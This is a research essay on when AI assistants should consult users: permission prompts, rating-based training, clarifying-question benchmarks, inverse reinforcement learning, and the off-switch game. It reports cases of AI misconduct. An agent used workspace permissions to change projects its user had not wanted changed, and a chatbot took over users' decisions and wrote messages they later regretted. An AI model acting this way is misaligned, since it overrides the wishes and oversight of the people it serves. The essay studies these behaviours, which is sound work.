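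One group approved or refused every action. Another group decided only on the actions that an AI model picked out. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved some of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked about them.

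| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked when a model flagged it | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules mostly left decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Before the simulated day began, participants had judged examples of what an assistant might do. When the assistant later asked people in this group about actions they had said it should never take, they approved 24 out of 56.

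Part of the difference between the groups comes from who saw the questions. People whose rule was "never" were not asked for permission to read their private messages, so those who were asked were more open to the idea. But this can't account for the difference in approval of the lounge pass. Of the 35 people in the group, 31 were asked about it and 19 said yes. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54 percent, compared with 32 percent among people who were asked about everything.

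Fatigue does not explain it well either. The people with rules answered about 11 questions on average, compared with 18 for those who were asked about everything, and they spent only around two minutes setting the rules and answering. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks. Yan's experiment can't show whether this is true, because the three designs differed in several ways at once. It was also a simulation in which nobody could lose money or privacy.

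These people had a good practical reason to choose "ask", so its popularity may not indicate a positive *d*, even though they usually agreed once asked. A rule about spending money had to cover both the airport ride that the user had requested and the lounge pass that she had not, so either "allow" or "never" would have been wrong some of the time. Choosing "ask" let them wait to decide until they knew what the purchase was.

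### Why wishes and behaviour diverge

Some people say they want to be asked and then approve requests without reading them. The nature of the requests explains much of this apparent inconsistency.

Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. Yan's participants took about eight seconds over each action when they had to approve every one, and at that pace 100 requests would take about 13 minutes. Each request also breaks the user's concentration or keeps the agent waiting until she notices it.

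Many approval requests are hard to judge. A request may show a technical command without making clear what it will do or whether anyone can undo it. Almost half of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they understood the agent's behaviour only partly or not at all. Agents often display their reasoning, but 42 percent of those surveyed sometimes skipped it because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. If a user cannot tell what she is approving, her approval gives the agent no information, and she is unlikely to feel that she has made a choice.

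Most requests are for steps that nobody would object to. With the made-up values in the meeting example, an agent should act without asking once *p* is above 0.78. If users want 97 percent of the actions that Claude Code proposes, then on average acting is worth 0.97 and asking is worth about 0.80. A few actions could do serious damage, and the agent should ask about those even when *p* is high. It should not ask about the rest, and users who click "allow" on those requests without reading them are acting sensibly.

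Surveys and records of behaviour often concern different actions. People who say they want an agent to ask first are probably imagining an email to their manager or a payment, whereas most of the requests they receive may be about opening files. Salerno and colleagues found that three-quarters of participants checked more carefully when the agent asked to change or delete something or gain wider access to the computer, and almost all were more willing to grant permission when it asked only to read. Clicking through trivial requests is therefore weak evidence of whether people would mind an agent sending emails for them without asking.

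### Asking about the plan

An agent could instead show its user a plan and ask for approval. When arranging a trip to Lisbon, the traveller's assistant might propose the 9:40 flight, a hotel near her meeting, a taxi from the airport and a message to her host. She could approve all of this at once, or answer a separate question about each booking, payment and form.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests to take a single action. The rejection rate for plans gives a *p* of 0.61. With the made-up values from the meeting example, that is well inside the range where the agent should ask, since asking is worth about 0.76 and acting only 0.61. Users may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and written in ordinary language. But plans also contain more to disagree with, and a rejection may mean only that the user wants one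 detail changed, so the gap between the two rates doesn't reflect attention alone.

When Claude Code stopped on its own, 35 percent of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, the most common reason. Only 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Questions like these give the user something to decide, although Anthropic notes that Claude Code may not always stop at the right moment.

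In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. According to a summary by Wheeler and colleagues, the quality of the plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected trust and performance. Pochampally and colleagues report that people easily misjudged how far to trust the agent when its plan was plausible but contained subtle errors. Approving a plan in advance therefore does not remove the need for later questions.

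An agent does not have to ask at every step. Salerno and colleagues describe a study in which Zhou and colleagues treated the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem and placed a few checkpoints within a task. The 48 participants preferred this to confirming everything at the end, when an early mistake might force the agent to start again. That advantage is practical, so the preference is not evidence of *d*. The study also compared checkpoints with a single confirmation after the work, so it does not show whether people would prefer them to a single approval beforehand.

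The traveller might sensibly approve the plan once and hear from the assistant again only if something changes, for example if the 9:40 sells out or the hotel costs twice as much as expected. An approved plan would also give the assistant clearer limits than a general permission does. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee had not wanted.

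It is unknown whether one question about a whole plan would also satisfy a person who likes being asked. A single approval might give her most of *d* with far fewer interruptions if she values having a say in the trip, but not if she enjoys picking the flight, hotel and restaurant herself. Researchers could test this by giving people an agent whose plans they never needed to correct and counting how many still chose to approve each plan.

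## Chatbots trained on people's ratings

Chatbots are crude value learners, because developers train them partly on which replies people prefer. A chatbot will learn to ask more questions or to stop asking them, depending on whether people reward it or mark it down for asking.

Chatbots ask questions for two reasons. One is to get missing information. If the traveller types "Find me a flight to San José on Tuesday", the chatbot may need to ask whether she means the city in California or the one in Costa Rica. The other reason is to let the user make a decision the chatbot could make. Once it has found the flight she would choose, it could ask whether she would rather pick one herself, and her reaction might reveal something about *d*. Most research on chatbots concerns questions that seek information, which have an obvious practical use.

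### From comparisons to a reward

The usual training method has three steps:

1. A rater reads a conversation and two possible replies, and picks the better reply.
2. Developers fit a second model, called a *reward model* or preference model, to many such choices. It gives each reply a score, with higher scores for the kinds of reply that raters tend to pick.
3. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

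The second step commonly assumes this relationship between scores and choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 70 percent of raters prefer a list of flights to California over a question about which San José the traveller means, the list gets a score about 0.85 higher than the question, and the chatbot learns to guess in similar cases. The score does not record why the raters preferred the list.

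Companies now also train chatbots on text generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

### Why raters may mark down a question

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that the chatbots of the time guessed what people meant instead of asking because raters saw only the next reply. If a rater has to choose between a list of flights and a clarifying question, the list looks more helpful, even if it turns out to be for the wrong country.

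There is some evidence for their suspicion. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examined a set of training data in which 13.8 percent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. However, a language model had supplied those preferences, and many of the questions were probably not requests for clarification. The paper also found that training on real human feedback made models less likely to ask questions or acknowledge what the other person had said, by an average of 7 or 12 percent depending on the training method.

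Zhang, Knox and Choi's solution was to compare replies only after seeing what they led to. Suppose ten people type the San José request, six of them meaning California and four Costa Rica. A list of flights to California satisfies six people. A question followed by the right list satisfies all ten, so the question is rated higher. If all ten had meant California, the two replies would tie, and the researchers would favour the direct answer to discourage needless questions. In effect, they assume that *d* is never greater than the burden of answering.

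They tested the method on 1,960 factual questions, with GPT-4 playing the users. One of their models was Llama 3, a small model from Meta. A version that always answered directly scored 24.8 out of 100 for how well its answers matched the ones users wanted, and a version that always asked first scored 31.5. Further training on preferences about single replies barely changed the second score, to 30.9, while training on how the conversation turned out raised it to 36.5.

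One-turn preferences therefore seem to be a poor guide to which questions are useful. But this comparison doesn't test whether raters would rather get an immediate answer than be asked a question, because the models in it always asked one.

Part of the improvement may also be artificial. Asking for clarification raised scores even on questions with only one reasonable interpretation. The simulated users knew the right answer, so their replies may have contained hints, although Zhang and colleagues removed replies that stated the answer outright. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints.

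Teaching a model when to ask was harder. When a version of the older Llama 2 could either ask or answer, its choice matched people's judgements of whether the question was ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time. Asking equally often but at random would have matched them 52.1 percent of the time.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each possible reply, they simulated how the conversation might continue, with another language model playing the user, and based the reward on the result:

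reward = success at the task − penalty for length + score for interactivity

This looks a little like the sum for the value of being asked. Task success includes the benefit of any information the chatbot gets by asking, and the length penalty represents the burden on the user. The interactivity score takes the place of *d*, but it came from a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The designers chose to reward interactivity and did not measure what being asked is worth to anybody.

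In one test, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an AI assistant, over at least eight turns. Some used an ordinary version of Llama 3.1, some the same model told to ask questions, and the rest CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent. Its users also spent 10.4 percent less time than users of the ordinary model and 15.6 percent less than users of the model told to ask questions. One person complained that the model told to ask questions kept repeating the same ones.

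So asking more questions can save time overall, presumably because users have less to correct later. The study doesn't show that people enjoyed being asked, because CollabLLM also produced better documents. About 57 percent of its users gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39 percent of the ordinary model's users.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave the models both clear and ambiguous questions about a conversation and recorded whether the models replied with a clarifying question.

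| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 before the training | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

CollabLLM asked much more often when it needed to, but also when it didn't. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a later training scheme that punishes needless questions directly. While information is still missing, the model loses 2 points for answering and 0.8 for asking about something else. It gains 0.8 for asking about some of the missing information and 1 for asking about all of it. Suppose a chatbot still doesn't know which San José the traveller means. If it asked whether she would like to pick the flight herself, it would presumably lose 0.8 points, even if she liked being asked.

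### How often chatbots ask

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they considered important for human agency, which they defined as a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting. One language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour in the voice of a user, and another scored the replies by deducting points for specific faults.

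| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2 |
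| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0 |

Twelve of the older models almost never asked clarifying questions, scoring under 10. The newest models tested, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81. Developers had evidently found ways to make chatbots ask, although the benchmark can't show whether they did so by changing how they used ratings. The scores may also depend on small details of the test. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit.

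Those models are more than a year old, but later results suggest that the problem persists. In April 2026, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues reported in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that leading coding agents scored 75 to 89 percent when they had all the information they needed, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to notice that something was missing or unclear. Further training could close the gap, so the agents' failure to ask does not seem to be a fixed limit.

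Other models ask too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) compared how well models clarified people's questions and penalized long conversations. K2-Think V2 usually worked out what the user meant but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before replying, did better than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

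The broadest recent test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), put ten leading models through 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7 percent of evaluations and avoided harmful ones in 53.1 percent. These totals combine 809 measures, on subjects as different as privacy and physical health, so they are less informative about asking and can't be compared with the scores for clarifying questions.

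### Handing a decision back

The "defer important decisions" test comes closer to measuring whether a chatbot hands a decision back to the user. The simulated user asks the chatbot to make a major choice, such as whether to quit a job, gives reasons why the chatbot should decide, and promises to act on its answer. Anthropic's models scored 59.5 on average, followed by those from Google (42.5), Meta (30.3), OpenAI (26.1) and xAI (17.8). Models from the same company could differ just as much, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 48.8 and its GPT-4.1 only 3.5. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

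A chatbot can score well on this test without doing what its user wants, because the user has explicitly asked not to decide, like the patients who wanted their doctor to choose. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that current chatbots should not make such decisions on the basis of one message. That is reasonable when a chatbot knows almost nothing about the user, but would be less reasonable if it knew which choice the user would make. The benchmark therefore measures whether chatbots follow a sensible rule for present conditions, and provides no evidence about *d*.

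A chatbot's replies may also be a poor guide to how it behaves when it can act. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested when AI agents should stop and ask, the same problem permission prompts are meant to solve. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when only judging what an agent should do.

### Advice that people like at the time

Users' ratings provide some evidence about how people react when a chatbot decides for them. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They considered a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality were inaccurate, her value judgements were not authentically her own, or her actions did not fit her values.

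The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person's values were, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort the user's beliefs, the user handed over moral judgements, or the user handed over actions that depended on her values. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

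Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of at least one type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In one common pattern, people asked what to say to a partner or an ex, and Claude wrote the whole message.

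The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some people who had sent a message written by Claude said "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users had come to believe something false got better ratings than average, perhaps because those users hadn't realised it was false.

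This pattern suggests that people can welcome having a decision made for them and regret it later. However, the low later ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. Users who were happy with the message they sent had less reason to come back and talk about it. Regret is also hard to interpret when the message ended a relationship, because the user may regret ending it more than letting a chatbot write the message.

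The high ratings also don't show that people preferred not to be asked, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that helped them work out their own answer. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting desire to defer to others.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would give a chatbot lower scores for handing a decision back. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, such as a request for a moral verdict, and generated 32 replies to each. A reply could avoid disempowering the user by asking for her consent first or by directing her back to her own values. The researchers then picked the replies that a standard reward model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little when they picked from a larger number. So this reward model did little to encourage a chatbot either to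 take over such decisions or to hand them back.

### Being asked for a preference

The experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people react when a chatbot leaves part of a decision to them. Its 180 participants used an assistant for everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves or have somebody else do it. Both options met the stated requirements. For the other half, the assistant picked an option at random without asking.

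People who had answered questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt that the assistant understood them better (5.4 against 4.9). They generally didn't think the questions took much effort to answer. But they also got plans that matched their preferences, and they asked for fewer changes for reasons of taste. The experiment can't separate the value of being asked from the value of a better plan, because it had no third group whose assistant got their preferences right without asking.

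The questions also made people less careful. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by delivering the lock a week after the deadline. Participants accepted 52 percent of these faulty plans unchanged if they had answered questions, and 39 percent if they had not. Those who had answered questions were most likely to accept a faulty plan when the mistake was in a part they had been asked about. Yet they rated the assistant higher, so a chatbot trained on those ratings would learn to ask such questions even though the questions made its users worse at catching its mistakes.

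## What a value learner could infer from this evidence

A reward model only has to predict which of two replies a rater will prefer. An assistant that acts for the traveller has to infer what she was trying to achieve with her past choices, because it will face situations those choices don't cover. The main method for doing this is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores what the machine does, and the machine learns behaviour that scores highly. The inverse method starts with a person's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function that explains it.

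### From choices back to wants

The method has three steps:

1. Assume a rule for how wants produce choices. A common one is that people usually pick the option they value more, and make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is large.
2. Try out many possible sets of wants, and calculate how likely the person's actual choices would be under each.
3. Keep the wants that make those choices most likely.

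Economists have long done something very similar to estimate what consumers want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two traditions arrived at essentially the same rule for the first step. The same rule also turns raters' choices into scores for a chatbot's replies.

The method can work very well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But a traveller's route doesn't show whether they enjoyed choosing it. To learn that, a machine needs data on when people choose for themselves and when they let someone else choose.

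### Three users who behave alike

Suppose a person can either make a choice herself or leave it to an assistant. The usual rule then becomes:

chance of keeping control = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*d* − *g*)))

Here *d* is the intrinsic value of choosing, minus the effort it takes. *g* is the gain she expects from delegating, which is negative if she thinks the assistant would do worse than she would. *b* is how consistently she picks the option she values more. When *b* is zero she decides at random, and when it is large she almost always picks that option.

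If she keeps control 73 percent of the time and *b* is 1, then *d* − *g* is about 1. Many combinations of *d* and *g* fit that. The table shows three, and how a user with each would behave if she learned exactly how much she would gain by delegating.

| User | *d* | *g* | Keeps control now | If she knew *g* was 0 | If she knew *g* was 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes choosing a little and expects no gain from the assistant | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 27% |
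| Likes choosing a lot, though she expects the assistant to do better | 3 | 2 | 73% | 95% | 73% |
| Doesn't care about choosing but distrusts the assistant | 0 | −1 | 73% | 50% | 12% |

Watching these users for another year under the same conditions would make the estimate of the 73 percent more precise, but it would not show which explanation for that figure is correct.

The learner also doesn't know *b*, which measures how consistently the woman chooses. If *b* were 2, the same 73 percent would mean that *d* − *g* was only 0.5. The learner can find *b* by putting a price on control. If she keeps control 73 percent of the time when it is free and half the time when it costs 1, then *d* − *g* must be 1, and the learner can calculate *b* from that. It still can't determine *d* and *g* separately.

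*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that always remains from ambiguity that better experiments can remove. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best choice the same, so no experiment can rule it out and it does no harm. Confusing *d* with *g* does harm, because the three users need different treatment as the assistant improves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the most extreme case of ambiguity, a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

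### Guessing what people believe

Economists often avoid the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and here it could be badly wrong. Suppose the assistant would improve the third user's results by 2, but she thinks it would make them worse by 1. A learner that assumes her belief is correct will set *g* at 2 and infer from her keeping control 73 percent of the time that her *d* is 3, when it is actually zero. The learner would keep asking her indefinitely, although she only needed evidence that the assistant would improve her results.

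A designer who leaves *d* out of the model makes the opposite mistake. The learner must then attribute every refusal to delegate to distrust or error. It might respond to each refusal by demonstrating its accuracy, which would annoy a user who already believed it was accurate but liked picking her own flights.

The formula's assumption about how people make mistakes can also be wrong. It treats mistakes as random, so a very careless person would keep control about half the time. But someone who approves an agent's requests without reading them says yes nearly always, and a learner using the formula would mistake this for strong and consistent agreement.

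*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that nobody can infer what a person wants from her behaviour without some assumption about how she plans. Watching her perform many different tasks may not solve the problem, and preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either. For example, a user who approves everything might want everything she approves, or she might want very little of it and be bad at refusing.

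In practice, a designer can build what psychologists know about fatigue, defaults and overconfidence into the learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several studies in which modelling people's uncertainty or mistakes can improve the inference, but notes that they assume a person follows the same policy throughout. That assumption poorly describes someone with a new assistant, because she is still finding out how good it is. Her *g* may rise every month while her *d* stays the same, and a learner that averages over the whole period will get both wrong.

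### Telling a wish from distrust

The cleanest solution is to fix *g* at zero, as Freundt and colleagues did by finding two lotteries that each participant liked equally. As the table shows, the three users would then keep control 73, 95 and 50 percent of the time, so the learner could tell them apart.

Another solution is to set *g* to a known value. If all three users were convinced that the assistant would improve their results by 2, only the one who really likes choosing would still usually choose for herself.

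The learner has to know what users believe after the assistant improves, not just that it has improved. Suppose each user comes to expect 1 more from delegating. Then *d* − *g* falls from 1 to 0 for all three, they all keep control half the time, and the learner still cannot tell them apart. An experimenter can partly establish participants' beliefs by stating an adviser's success rate and asking how well they think they would do themselves. An assistant could similarly show its user its record and ask what she expects from it.

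When people's wants are known, their choices can reveal their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to serve. The economists could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so the choice of serve revealed what the server believed would win it. With consultation, the wants are unknown, so the learner has to establish what people believe in order to infer what they want.

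Changing the situation can help more generally. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in two environments that work differently enough. But the observer has to know how each environment works, and the method usually assumes the person does too.

An assistant could easily create such situations by occasionally finding two flights that it expects the traveller to like equally, and offering either to pick one or to let her do it. If she regularly chooses to pick, that is some evidence of a positive *d*. But the assistant's prediction could be wrong, and she may be picking because she prefers one of the flights.

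### What to keep from the eight kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence on consultation leaves *g* unknown. The table compares a naive learner, which takes people's behaviour at face value, with a careful one.

| Evidence | Level tested | What a naive learner would conclude | What else could explain the data | What a careful learner could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priced choices | Decision right | Everybody wants to choose | Dislike of chance, whims over small sums | *d* differs between people and is often small |
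| Refusals of better-performing AI | Decision right or veto | People will sacrifice results for control | Doubts about the AI, overconfidence, enjoyment of the task | The final say matters more in dating than in small investments |
| Fairness experiments | Voice | Any chance to comment will please people | Hope of influence, a wish for kinder treatment later | Being heard can matter even without influence, perhaps only if somebody seems to be listening |
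| Medicine | Voice and decision right | Patients who leave decisions to the doctor don't want questions | Survey wording, doctors' ignorance of what patients care about | Wanting to be asked and wanting to decide are different wishes |
| Preference prediction | None, because a forecast replaces the person's answer | An accurate forecast makes asking unnecessary | Patients in the scenarios could not answer for themselves | Most people want a forecast to advise their family, and a forecast is not permission |
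| Physical automation | Veto for pilots, mostly decision rights for robot users | People want to control machines themselves | Fear of accidents, satisfaction in a skill | Workload, risk and the kind of task change how much control people want |
| Software agents | Mostly veto | Users who click "allow" don't mind what the agent does | Fatigue, unclear requests, reasonable trust in routine steps | People care more about emails and deletions than about opening files |
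| Chatbot ratings | Mostly voice | Highly rated behaviour is what people want | Raters judging only the next reply, better results after a question | Ratings at the time can differ from later ones, and say little about *d* |

A value learner should give the priced choices the most weight when estimating *d*, because only they hold *g* close to zero. The other studies are more useful for learning which kinds of involvement people distinguish and when they want each kind.

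Some studies mix several levels. In the bargaining game, the preference for the AI advisor doesn't show whether players valued rewriting its offers or just being able to reject them. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining delegation with a short window for the user to veto the AI's move. Testing that version would help separate people who want to write the offer from people who only want to be able to stop it.

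### People who would rather not be asked

A learner also needs more than the average value of *d*. Suppose 73 percent of users gain 1 from each question and the other 27 percent lose 2. The average gain is 0.19, so a learner with only the average will ask everybody, and 27 percent of users will be worse off each time. If it could ask only the users who gain, the average gain across all users would be 0.73.

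A value learner should therefore estimate a distribution of how much people value being asked, allow it to extend below zero, and use it as a starting point for each new user. Suppose people who like being asked skip a fifth of the assistant's questions, while people who dislike it skip four-fifths. When a new user skips her first question, the chance that she dislikes being asked rises from 27 to about 60 percent. If she skips the second too, it rises to about 86 percent. The second increase assumes that the two skips are independent evidence. If she skipped both while running for a train, the second skip adds little evidence.

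A value learner that discarded inconsistent users as noise might exclude many of the people who would rather not choose. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, 22 percent of the most consistent participants put a negative value on choosing, compared with 34 percent of those who were moderately consistent. People who like leaving close decisions to chance could look inconsistent because of that preference.

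*d* probably varies even for one person. Freundt and colleagues suggest that autonomy may be like other goods, so that each additional choice is worth less than the last. Someone who makes decisions all day at work may not want to choose an airplane seat as well. They also raise the possibility that choosing changes how much a person values the result, in which case *d* would depend on what the person is choosing. A learner should therefore be much less certain about a *d* estimated from small lotteries when applying it to someone's choice of home.

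Culture also limits transfer. In their nine-country study, Freundt and Herz found suggestive evidence that differences in the preference for choosing are related to *power distance*, a measure of how people perceive hierarchy and how much of it they prefer. The differences were not related to measures of individualism, but they helped predict how much managers in a country delegate decisions. Nine countries are very few for such comparisons, so a learner shouldn't set anyone's *d* from a national score.

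Some attitudes to choice seem to vary much less between countries. Ferreira et al., in *Freedom counts*, asked people to rank sets of options and found that a large majority judged freedom by the number of options. People's rules for judging which set would leave someone better off varied much more. Both results were similar across countries. This is compatible with the nine-country study, because people can agree on what counts as more freedom and still differ in how much they want for themselves.

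### Showing and telling

If choices are ambiguous, a value learner might learn more from what people say they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. Its analysis covers 267 American adults, who made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had a financial reason to write clearly. Later they made 13 new choices, which copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each given different information, tried to predict.

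| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices did slightly better than instructions. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions, or from questions designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. The easy questions were less useful, presumably because nearly everybody answers them the same way.

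The trouble seems to be how people write instructions, more than language itself. The AI's instructions were on average more than six times as long as people's own, and predicted about as well as the choices did. People whose choices departed most from standard theory were harder to predict by either method, but especially from their instructions, perhaps because their preferences are harder to put into words.

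Participants varied widely around the average. Choices worked better for 46 percent of them and instructions for 28 percent, with a tie for the rest. People were also poor at telling which worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56 percent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

What a person appears to want can even depend on which AI model she uses. Ellis and Huang gave AI models both a person's choices and her instructions in cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time.

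These results may not carry over to the wish to be asked. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which favours learning from choices. The AI also only had to predict what people would pick, not why. Past choices would predict the behaviour of the three users equally well until their beliefs about the assistant changed. What users say has an advantage in that case, because a user can say that she would still like to pick her own flight even if the assistant were always right. Nobody has tested how accurately people can say this about themselves.

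### Asking once how often to ask

A standing wish is also easier to state than to demonstrate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning. Saying so takes much less work than making coffee at eight for several days while a machine watches. The traveller could likewise tell her assistant to book any flight under £300 and ask about the rest.

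Asking the user once how often she wants to be consulted takes her little effort and spares people who dislike being asked from hundreds more questions, and her answer gives the assistant actual permission. But any of the three users could answer "always ask me first." An assistant would do better to ask two things: how often it should check with her for now, and whether she would still want it to check if it always found the flight she would have chosen. If she says no to the second, it can check less often once she has seen enough of its record to trust it. If she says yes, it shouldn't stop checking just because its record has improved.

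She may struggle to imagine an assistant that is always right, and her answer may still reflect some distrust. She may also say "ask" just to put off deciding, as most of Yan's participants did when they wrote rules for an agent. The question also raises a matter she might have preferred nobody to raise. It probably makes sense to wait a few weeks before asking it, until she knows what the assistant's questions are like, and to make her answer easy to change. A wish she stated once, before she had any experience, shouldn't bind her for years.

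### Does the machine need a concept of autonomy?

All of this assumes that designers put *d* into the model explicitly. The AI alignment researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano once debated whether that is necessary. Taylor was considering machines that infer a person's current goals from her behaviour, such as completing a particular job application. Such a machine might keep pursuing the goal after she had lost interest in the job. People want to stay free to change their aims, and a machine that had learned this preference for autonomy would avoid doing so. But Taylor thought autonomy was a complex concept that would be hard for a machine to learn, and she wanted researchers to model it explicitly.

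Christiano doubted that the preference had any simple definition, but he thought the machine could do without one. People predictably turn down actions that would greatly reduce their autonomy, and they don't lock in their own passing goals. A machine that reproduced human behaviour reasonably well would therefore learn both facts from its data. If it didn't, it would presumably fail at much else, and the problem would be with value learning in general.

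Taylor largely accepted this. She agreed that a good learner should acquire the preference along with everything else, and that the hard part was carrying it over to unfamiliar situations. She still worried that a system built to learn fairly concrete wants might have no way to represent the preference, and so would be unable to learn it. Christiano was pessimistic about carrying human judgements over to very different situations, but didn't think a detailed understanding of autonomy in particular would help much.

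The autonomy they discussed is broader than *d*, and much of it is instrumental, since a person who can change her aims can correct her mistakes. Still, the three users show why Christiano's point about unfamiliar situations matters here. A machine could reproduce the behaviour of all three perfectly without being able to predict what they would do once they trusted it completely. Rawat and Rust also argue mathematically that different reward functions can explain past behaviour equally well but predict different behaviour when the environment changes.

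Adding *d* to the model would address Taylor's worry, at least for this narrow part of autonomy. This takes only one extra number per person, though the machine would still have to estimate that number.

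## Whether a learned wish to be asked would keep a machine asking

A machine that has learned *d* still has to weigh it against everything else it has learned. AI researchers have spent about a decade on the closely related question of when a machine that serves a person gains anything by letting her stop it.

Researchers usually study this with *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward. The reward depends on the person's goals, which she knows and the machine has to infer from what she does. An early name for these games was *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list three principles behind the approach. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are,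 and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Some researchers hope to train AI assistants this way instead of on people's ratings, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) develops better techniques for solving the games.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple assistance game in which a machine is considering one action. The machine can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. She knows what the action is worth to her, but the machine has only an estimate. Switching off is worth zero.

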